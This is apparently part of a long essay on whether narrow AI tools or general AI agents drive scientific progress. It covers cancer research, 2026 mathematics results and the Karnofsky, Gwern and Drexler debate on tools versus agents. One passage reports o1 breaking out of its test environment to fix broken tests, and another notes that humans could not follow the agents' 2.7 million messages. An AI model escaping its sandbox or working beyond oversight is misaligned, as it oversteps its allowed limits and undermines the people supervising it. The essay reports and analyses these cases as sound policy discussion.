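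Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that Dave Ricks, Eli Lilly's chief executive, thinks the future lies in building many models of "narrow prediction problems", because biology does not follow consistent rules as human language does. Ricks also thinks people are still "like a toddler in the language of biology", with or without AI.

### Javorsky's case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

In March 2026 Emilia Javorsky argued in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that a lack of intelligence is not what holds back cancer research. She directs the Futures Program at Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, so her essay is part of the same campaign against building superintelligence, though it makes a separate argument.

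Her first reason is the complexity of biology. AI does best where it has complete rules, as in chess, or plentiful data, as with protein structures. Nobody can use the laws of physics to calculate how a human body will respond to a drug, so researchers have to measure it. Cancer is especially difficult because it is many diseases, and what has gone wrong can vary even between cells in the same tumour.

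The measurements are often poor. American hospitals designed their electronic records largely for billing. According to Javorsky, up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI system trained on the published literature would learn errors along with facts. Transformer notes that measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same tumour cells evolve.

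Time is another limit, because a trial that measures whether patients live longer has to follow them long enough to find out. Some of the remaining obstacles are financial. Javorsky gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI in 2020 and that patients still cannot get. She blames the poor profits from antibiotics rather than the science. However, the published evidence for halicin came from bacteria and mice, and by her own figures 97 per cent of cures in mice fail in humans, so we don't know whether halicin would have passed trials in people.

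The weakest part of Javorsky's case is her claim that cancer deaths and drug approvals have stayed largely flat while biomedical knowledge has grown enormously. The estimate that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days measures the volume of information, not how well anyone understands disease. Outcomes have also improved more than she allows. According to the American Cancer Society, the US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. US regulators now approve roughly twice as many new drugs a year as in the late 2000s. The growth in knowledge may therefore have helped, though slowly.

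### More ideas than scientists can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. If research were mainly short of intelligence, a tool that supplied more of it should have eased this backlog.

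About 44 per cent also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the time they save on checking its output.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and the answers are the scientists' own estimates. It also covers both LLMs and specialised models, which scientists tend to use for different tasks, so it can't show which lengthened the backlog. A longer backlog is not necessarily bad, because AI could still help laboratories choose better what to test, as it could with drugs. If AI can rank 50 untested ideas well enough for a laboratory to start with the best five, the laboratory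 gains even though the other 45 never get tested.

Robots could run more experiments, but so far they manage only a limited range. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories with AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder.

### Amodei's case for general AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case on the other side in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI will allow biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, rather than a better AlphaFold. They could plan research, direct experiments through robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things.

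Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology depends on a few discoveries, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, that make many others possible. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who published notes on Amodei's essay, calls this point "powerfully compelling". If it is right, many AI systems working as skilled researchers could speed up such discoveries, and Amodei guesses that the rate could rise at least tenfold.

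This partly answers Javorsky's objection that biology lacks data, because Amodei can reply that better researchers would invent better ways to collect it. Javorsky's answer, in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, is that there are already more human scientists than anyone can supply with laboratory space and equipment. That is a good reason to doubt that more scientists of ordinary ability would help much, but a weaker reason to doubt Amodei's claim about exceptional ones.

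Amodei accepts that experiments take time, and says he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". But he thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or uncertain effects. The COVID-19 vaccines worked well and took about nine months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he asks regulators to prepare for many treatments that work very well from the start. Javorsky objects that COVID-19 runs its course in about two weeks, whereas chronic diseases take decades. According to Transformer, the scientist Ruxandra Teslo argues more generally that improving a drug's chance of working does not make it faster to prove that it works.

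### How much a better drug shortens its trial

The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1 / *d*², where *d* is the size of the drug's effect relative to the natural variation between patients. A trial of a drug with twice the effect therefore needs a quarter as many patients.

Suppose a trial of an ordinary drug needs 400 patients, and hospitals can recruit 20 a month. Recruitment takes 20 months. A drug with twice the effect needs 100 patients, so recruitment takes five months. The total also depends on how long doctors must follow the last patient to join:

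| Length of follow-up | Ordinary drug | Drug with twice the effect | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20.5 months | 5.5 months | 73% |
| 1 year | 32 months | 17 months | 47% |
| 5 years | 80 months | 65 months | 19% |

Amodei's argument works well for infections and much less well for a cancer trial that has to establish whether patients stay in remission for five years. A trial can stop early if one group is doing far better, so an exceptional cancer drug would save more than the last row suggests. But a small trial can miss rare side effects, and regulators might insist on a large one for that reason alone.

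Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives another reason why trials would not become a formality. Besides confirming that a drug works, trials teach researchers about the disease and how the drug affects it. An AI system that designs drugs needs that knowledge too.

A reliable early sign of success, called a surrogate biomarker, would save the most time. If a blood test after three months could predict who would be in remission after five years, the trial could end years earlier. Javorsky and Amodei both want better measures of this kind. But to show that the test predicts remission, researchers need data from patients who were followed for five years. Old trials with stored blood samples might supply some of that evidence. Otherwise researchers have to follow new patients for five years, however intelligent the system that proposed the test.

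### The same obstacles hold back narrow tools

Most of Javorsky's argument applies to narrow tools as much as to superintelligence. A narrow tool cannot shorten a five-year trial or make an antibiotic profitable, and it learns from the same flawed data. She accepts this, writing in *The Roadmap Forward*, the last part of her essay, that promising AI projects for cancer "will fail to meet their potential" under present conditions.

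She wants more money for tools in areas where the data are already good, such as finding breast cancer in scans, predicting whether a compound will be toxic and helping surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. She also lists ten obstacles to remove, most of which require little new AI. For example, she wants funders to reward scientists for publishing failed experiments, laboratories to replace mouse tests with models grown from human tissue, and regulators to approve some drugs earlier but withdraw them quickly if later trials fail. She says the most valuable technical problem in medicine is finding ways to tell early whether a treatment is working.

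Her essay therefore supports one part of the tool-AI argument better than another. If waiting, money and missing data are the main limits, people would lose little medical progress by not building superintelligence, as Aguirre claims. But they should also expect modest gains from tools until governments and companies carry out the reforms, many of which people have tried and failed to make for decades. So the better medicine promised in Aguirre's third premise depends heavily on changes that have little to do with AI.

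Javorsky also argues that spending on superintelligence takes money from medicine. She compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that private investors expected to spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But investors who gave up on superintelligence would not necessarily fund cancer research instead.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with Javorsky that beating cancer requires changes to how companies develop and test drugs, but he thinks it also requires deeper forms of AI that can reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. The choice between narrow tools and general AI matters most for obstacles that better research could remove, such as the failure to find the right targets, and least where the only remaining step is to treat patients and wait for the results.

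## What general-purpose AI has achieved in science by comparison

We can compare narrow tools and general AI fairly in mathematics, but not yet in medicine, where drug trials take too long. A proof needs no patients or laboratory, a computer can often check it within a day, and AI companies have tried both kinds of system on hard mathematical problems.

### From silver to gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean and learned by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate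 the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six new problems and reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, and it finished within the students' time limit. Georgiev and colleagues note that an OpenAI model also reached gold that year.

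The comparison is flawed because the two sets of problems differed, AlphaProof contains a language model, and Google DeepMind had given Deep Think extra training on mathematical proofs. Still, one general model did better than two specialised systems, without needing people to translate the problems into a formal language.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He later offered $500 for an answer to the main question about this problem.

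A square grid is a good start. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2*n* pairs. But each point also has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, the same *n* points have about 8*n* pairs. By choosing the distance more and more cleverly as the grid grows, Erdős reached

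n<sup>1 + C / log log n</sup>

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with every arrangement, so that nobody could do much better than the grid.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor n<sup>0.014</sup> is only about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10<sup>100</sup> points, but it keeps growing, which Erdős had thought impossible.

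The grid points correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, called number fields, which it made more complicated without limit while keeping the size of the points fixed. Number theorists had long known that suitable fields exist. Sawin explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) why people had probably missed the idea. If we take any single number field and let the set of points grow in the usual way, we get exactly Erdős's old count, so nothing suggests that a different field would help.

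OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added search procedure. Its staff gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and it wrote this proof in one go. They then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine outside mathematicians confirmed the result and wrote a shorter proof, in which Sawin replaced one of the harder steps with a simpler one.

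The nine were impressed to different degrees. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and thought no earlier AI proof came close. But he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof. He suggests measuring how hard a proof is by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the simple hint "look for a counterexample" would have helped a great deal, because most people believed Erdős. Gowers guesses the full list would be fairly short.

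Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thought mathematicians learned something about geometry from the result, though less than they would have from a proof of the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them and asked for one, but nobody had a reason to. She also points out that we can't learn from one success how often AI models produce wrong proofs. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

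### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. Two require a proof that the flow stays smooth, and the other two require an example in which it stops being smooth.

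OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof of both breakdown versions of the problem. A fluid starts at rest, an outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long thread. The force stays smooth throughout, even as the speed grows without bound. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but almost cancel one another, and the force equals the small remainder.

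OpenAI launched the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It set groups of AI agents to work on all the institute's open problems and on a few easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 of them solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents and finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

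The Lean check mattered because the written proof, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is well over 100 pages long. The shortened version of the unit distance proof is only a few pages long, and Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, suspects that people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

People were more involved here than in May. OpenAI's researchers gave the different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and encouraged varied approaches. When the agents had solved the problem without viscosity, the researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

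Mathematicians outside the company had also made progress before the agents did. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the agents used. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already solved a version of the problem without viscosity but with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they were first. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. But the two had used OpenAI's products, and the company says it can't rule out that anonymised data from that use helped improve its models.

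### Local smoothing and the October releases

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give figures that partly answer Wood's complaint about unseen failures:

| Problems and proofs | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Open problems that OpenAI gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems covered in the release | 372 |
| Share of the 372 that OpenAI lists as fully solved | 63% |
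| Share with only special cases solved | 27% |
| Share with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Share that are counterexamples | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs by then | 14 |

About 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6 per cent, therefore have full solutions. The success rate is low, but this is still a very large number of results. Gowers was relieved in May that the model had only found a counterexample, but most of these results are general proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, far less than the Navier–Stokes effort. They also note that OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't fully judge how much its staff helped with the rest.

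Later that month an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. Waves can focus at one point, as ripples in a round pool meet in the middle. The conjecture is that the most extreme focusing must be brief, so the waves are usually much less concentrated than at their peak. A proof in every dimension also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it can't have a lower dimension than the space around it.

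杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the proof by OpenAI's model depends on a new auxiliary equation for waves. Mathematicians had already proved cases of both conjectures. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day.

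Outside mathematicians contributed little to finding this proof beyond the earlier work it built on. Their main task was to understand the proof afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked experts to organise groups to understand them. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and what else the method can do.

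### How these results compare with AlphaEvolve's

The 2026 results are far more important than AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound in one of Erdős's problems by an amount in the sixth decimal place, while OpenAI's model overturned a nearly 80-year-old belief about another. AlphaEvolve also improved the smallest terms in a formula for Kakeya sets on a finite grid, whereas the October proof settled the Kakeya conjecture for ordinary space in every dimension.

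Much of this difference comes from AlphaEvolve's reliance on an evaluator. An evaluator could count the unit distances among 1,000 points, but n<sup>0.014</sup> is only 1.1 at that size, and checking finite sets of points cannot establish what happens as *n* grows without limit. A general model can write an argument that covers every case. Lean can check such arguments in almost any branch of mathematics, so nobody has to write a new evaluator for each problem. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

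The comparison is somewhat unfair to narrow systems because the general models are newer, companies have put far more computation into them, and AlphaEvolve combines general and specialised methods. General models have also not replaced specialised search in every area of mathematics.

AI has helped find elliptic curves of record rank, but with a technique that was already known. These curves have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and the rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. Mathematicians have searched for curves of high rank for decades. The record was 29 in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI helped raise it to 31 in August 2026, and it has since reached 32, after a search of roughly 10<sup>19</sup> curves. All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which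 involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. An amateur number theorist, Samuel Li, has since found several other useful surfaces. By late November, no person or AI system seemed to have come up with an idea for reaching much higher ranks.

### Protein structure and weather

The leading systems in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are still specialised. None of the studies discussed here reports an LLM that matches them on its own.

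This is unsurprising for weather, given the size of a forecast. A ten-day GraphCast forecast contains about 9 billion numbers (227 values at a million points, for 40 steps). An LLM would need tens of billions of tokens to write out one such forecast. For comparison, the agents that solved Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens in total.

A general-purpose agent can run GraphCast or AlphaFold as a scientist would, instead of generating the predictions itself, and then decide what to do with the output. If agents do this well, the success of specialised models is no longer an argument against general ones, because a general system can use them.

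James Zou's group at Stanford tested such a combination in 2025 by using LLM agents to design nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, that would bind to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents acted as a lead scientist and a team of specialists, with general guidance from a human researcher. They chose three specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together, and combined them into a procedure that produced 92 nanobodies for the laboratory to test. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound strongly to the original virus. Human experts might have done as well with the same three programs, but the agents did much of the planning that experts normally do.

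A more recent project used far more agents on existing data. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used thousands of agents running on a model called GPT-Rosalind to analyse measurements from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting particular genes with the scientific literature and suggested biological mechanisms that might explain those effects. Scientists still have to test these suggestions, which for now add to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

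General models also help with work that nobody would build a specialised system for. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68 per cent had used it to develop research ideas. These scientists had already chosen to use ChatGPT, so the figure can't be generalised to all scientists.

### Whether usefulness and danger have the same source

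Some people argue that general agents will do far more for science and health than any number of systems like AlphaFold. A discovery helps patients only after other people have developed, manufactured and delivered something based on it. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, for example, because the scanners depend on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. Agents that can do most kinds of human work could speed up nearly all of this process, while a narrow medical tool speeds up one part of it.

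The formula for bottlenecks supports this. A tool that cuts the time for a tenth of a project to zero speeds up the whole by only 11 per cent, whereas an agent that makes every stage 1.5 times as fast speeds it up by 50 per cent. Even if half the project is waiting that no agent can shorten, the agent speeds up the whole by 20 per cent, because 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.5) = 1.2.

If agents are this useful because of the same breadth and independence that make them hard to control, nobody can remove the danger without removing most of the benefit. General-purpose AI's results in mathematics in 2026 have also made it much harder to argue that most of AI's contributions to science have come from specialised systems like AlphaFold. Defenders of narrow AI used to make that argument, add that LLMs had caused most of the trouble, and conclude that governments could speed up specialised systems and slow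 down LLMs.

But the same results suggest that usefulness depends on generality and capability more consistently than on autonomy. The unit distance proof needed a very capable model with broad enough knowledge of mathematics to connect geometry with number theory. The model needed little autonomy, because it received a problem and returned an answer, which people then checked. Most of the October results used about three hours of computing each, not days of work by thousands of agents.

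Navier–Stokes fits the argument better, because the speed there did come from letting the agents act with little supervision. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages. At ten seconds each, one person would need 7,500 hours to read them all, or almost four years of full-time work. OpenAI's staff could redirect the groups of agents and monitor them with software, but they could not have followed the work in detail without slowing it down enormously.

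Aguirre could reply that people would have reached the same results with tools. Alpöge and Buckmaster, two mathematicians who used AI products in their own research, had already solved a closely related problem. Wood's view that experts could have found the unit distance counterexample also supports this reply. Neither shows that people would have reached these results soon, and working through 4,000 open problems, as OpenAI's model did, would take an implausible number of experts. Mathematics would therefore have lost a great deal if AI development had stopped at narrow systems, and Aguirre's third premise holds only if tool AI includes strong general models under human direction.

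The case for narrow systems is stronger where knowledge depends on measurement. Mathematics suits general models unusually well, since all the material they need is already written down and a computer can check the answer. But reasoning cannot replace measurements such as protein structures and temperature records. Specialised models make the most of these data once people have collected them, and general agents depend on the same data. Agents may help to collect more by designing better experiments or, as far as today's robots allow, running them. The large gains in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that general agents will soon bring equally large gains in biology.

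## Whether these systems are tools, and whether they stay tools

AlphaFold does nothing until someone gives it a sequence, but an agent that uses AlphaFold may choose which sequences to try. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends on how much it does on its own, as well as how good it is and how many tasks it can do. Aguirre does not want these three properties combined.

### Where each system stands

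The table includes the A-Lab, because it is the only system discussed so far that runs physical experiments by itself.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Far beyond people at predicting structures | Molecular structures only | None: returns a structure on request |
| GraphCast | Better on average than the best physics model of its time | Weather only | None: returns a forecast on request |
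| GNoME | Fast, fairly accurate estimates of energy | Inorganic crystals only | Low: picks which crystals to calculate next |
| AlphaTensor, AlphaDev | Slightly beyond the best human results | One kind of game each | High inside the game, none outside it |
| A-Lab | Makes many compounds without a recipe, but misidentified some | One kind of experiment | Moderate: chooses recipes and directs robots |
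| FunSearch | New records on a few problems | Short programs that an evaluator can score | Low: follows a fixed loop |
| AlphaEvolve | New records on many problems | Any program that an evaluator can score | Moderate: searches for hours or days unaided |

AlphaDev pursues a goal over many steps and reacts to the results, so it meets the usual definition of an agent. But its only action is to add an instruction to a program. The A-Lab takes physical actions, but these amount to mixing and heating powders, and a bad decision usually wastes one sample.

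AlphaEvolve is the hardest of these systems to classify. Novikov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it was becoming a "versatile, general-purpose system", and Google now uses it regularly to design AI chips. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, described one of its circuit designs as counterintuitive but so efficient that it went into the next generation of chips. Engineers can't easily check such a design by eye, so their control over it depends on good tests.

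AlphaEvolve still needs a person to write the evaluator and decide whether to use what it finds, so its autonomy is limited, though it is capable and fairly general. *Keep the Future Human* permits systems with two of these three properties, but warns that managing them will take major effort.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The debate about tools and agents is older than these systems. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued for tools while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a research group that hoped to design a safe superintelligent agent.

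Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. The software has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the driver onto a particular road. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent start in the same way:

1. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have.
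2. The tool then explains the result to its user, whereas the agent carries out the action.

A tool in this sense doesn't have to be narrow. Karnofsky thought even AGI could work as a tool, and that people should expect it to, since practically all existing software could. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was far from narrow, but it worked as a tool by this standard because it returned a proof for people to check.

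One objection was that a tool needs data and collecting data means acting. Karnofsky replied that a tool could work from the data it was given and recommend what to collect next. People could later stop requiring approval for steps that had proved reliable. The A-Lab, which collects its own data within one kind of experiment, is close to what he described. Its known failures were misreadings of X-ray patterns, not attempts to do something its designers had ruled out.

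Others told Karnofsky that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so they would probably ignore any theory of safe agents too. He wanted to stop them from launching unsafe agents, which is also the purpose of Aguirre's legal limits.

These systems have so far supported Karnofsky's view that programmers can separate calculating from acting. AlphaDev's developers translated its routines by hand and submitted them to LLVM like any other code. The separation is less clear when the calculation itself consists of actions, as with AlphaEvolve, which may run thousands of programs before it reports a result.

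Karnofsky also expected tools to be transparent, but AlphaFold is not. It returns coordinates and confidence scores without reasons. When AlphaFold 3 places a drug in a pocket that can no longer hold it, the confidence score is often high, so the user gets no warning and can be misled even though the system has no motive to deceive.

### Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would displace tools even if tools worked as Karnofsky described.

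Part of the argument is economic. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. A person who must approve every step also slows the system down. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system needs for a decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. In chess, strong players first used programs to check their own moves, and later chose among moves that the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams of people and programs were increasingly losing because of the people's mistakes.

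Gwern gives more weight to a second claim, that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a hard case. AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that those games did not contain.

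Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only report its conclusions. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out the effort of keeping the agent under control.

Several of the systems support the claim about learning. GNoME became far more accurate by choosing which crystals to calculate and learning from the results. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev learned by playing games. AgenticEvolve improved on similar systems by letting an LLM run its own experiments.

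But GNoME, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev acted inside a computer, and they produced lists of crystals and pieces of code, such as a sorting routine, which are not agents even if an agent found them. The difference between how a system was made and what it does also explains why both sides of the debate can cite AlphaGo. Gwern uses the way it learned to show that agents learn better than tools. Aguirre is describing what it can do now, which is play Go, when he cites it as a narrow system that is easy to control.

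AlphaFold and GraphCast have not turned into agents either. AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2, and WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite images, but each still only returns a prediction. Letting the systems act during training would probably have added little, because the archives of protein structures and past weather already contained the right answers.

Google's engineers chose AlphaEvolve's formula as the tool for scheduling work in the company's data centres, instead of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

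There is economic pressure to turn tools into agents, but so far it seems to affect the software around narrow systems more than the systems themselves. Predicting a protein structure is only one step towards the drug a company wants, and an agent that decides which structures to predict and which molecules to test can take over more of the steps. In the nanobody project at Stanford, LLM agents did much of this planning, while the version of AlphaFold they used only predicted structures. A regulator who inspected only AlphaFold would miss the agents in such a project.

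LLMs are under more direct pressure to become agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that developers cannot make AI docile just by wanting to, because training it to be effective also tends to make it more driven. It also says that companies deliberately make their models more agentic because customers want that. Its example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Because o1 is a general-purpose model, the example is more a warning about the LLM inside AlphaEvolve than about AlphaFold.

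### Drexler's world of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI could become superintelligent but questioned whether it had to be an agent. He described a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, including services that develop new ones. Together, they could do whatever a general AI could.

Broad knowledge doesn't have to come with broad goals. Drexler's example was translation. An excellent translation system might need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. FunSearch uses its LLM in much the same way, since the LLM only reads two programs and writes a third.

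Drexler thought the practical incentives to build AGI agents were surprisingly weak, since companies and armies care about what AI does for them and separate services could do all of those tasks. Separate services are also easier to check, because people can test each one alone, compare rival versions and use one to look for faults in another. AlphaEvolve's developers did something similar when they added a separate AI to look for known loopholes before an expensive search.

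AlphaFold and GraphCast are bounded services of the kind Drexler had in mind, and AlphaEvolve fits his account of how AI would speed up AI research. It helps design Google's chips and train Gemini, whose models write AlphaEvolve's programs. Engineers decide what to adopt at each stage, and no single program rewrites itself. Drexler also expected search to depend on human insight for some time, because people would have to define what to search. That was true of the uncertainty inequality, where a better family of functions mattered far more than a better search.

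His view of the incentives has held up less well. One LLM can now translate, write code and prove theorems, so a company that wants many services no longer needs a separate system for each. Even biologists, who have excellent specialised tools, widely use general ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reported in October 2026 that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge the use of an LLM, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. An acknowledgement doesn't show how much the LLM contributed, and some researchers may have used it only to polish their English.

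Part of Drexler's case is true by definition, because he counts anything a general AI could usefully do as a possible service, including the work of agents with limited tasks. The open question is whether people will keep the services limited. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought someone would probably build AGI unless others prevented it, and advanced services would make it easier to build.

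### What a limit on computation would cover

Aguirre's proposed cap on training computation, which would start at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, does not require distinguishing tools from agents. It includes no list of permitted systems, but *Keep the Future Human* assumes that narrow scientific systems need far less computation than the cap allows, so the cap would not restrict them in practice.

Aguirre's figures imply that AlphaFold used about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, which is probably too low. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days, or 950,000 seconds, on 64 chips that could each perform up to 1.23 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The most it could have used is therefore

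64 × 1.23 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 950,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

Chips rarely run at full speed, but even a third of this total would be more than ten times Aguirre's figure. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 newer chips, each capable of 2.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which gives at most 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The table compares these results with estimates for other models from Epoch AI, which calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative:

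| Model | Training computation | Cap divided by this figure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | At most 7.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | At least 130,000 |
| GraphCast (2023) | At most 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | At least 47,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | More than 10<sup>23</sup> | Less than 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 |

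Aguirre's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even a cap a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>24</sup>, would allow AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast while blocking all three LLMs in the table.

Later narrow systems will use more computation, but they are still far below the cap. Epoch AI found that the computation used for the largest specialised protein models had recently grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, models now 100,000 times below the cap would take about 15 years to reach it. The growth estimate is very uncertain, and at the top of its range, a factor of 7.4 a year, they would take about six years.

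The computation used to train general models is growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used half the computation allowed under Aguirre's cap. On that trend, the largest runs would have passed the cap about five months later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they did, because Epoch AI has no estimate for most of the leading models of 2026. It projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027.

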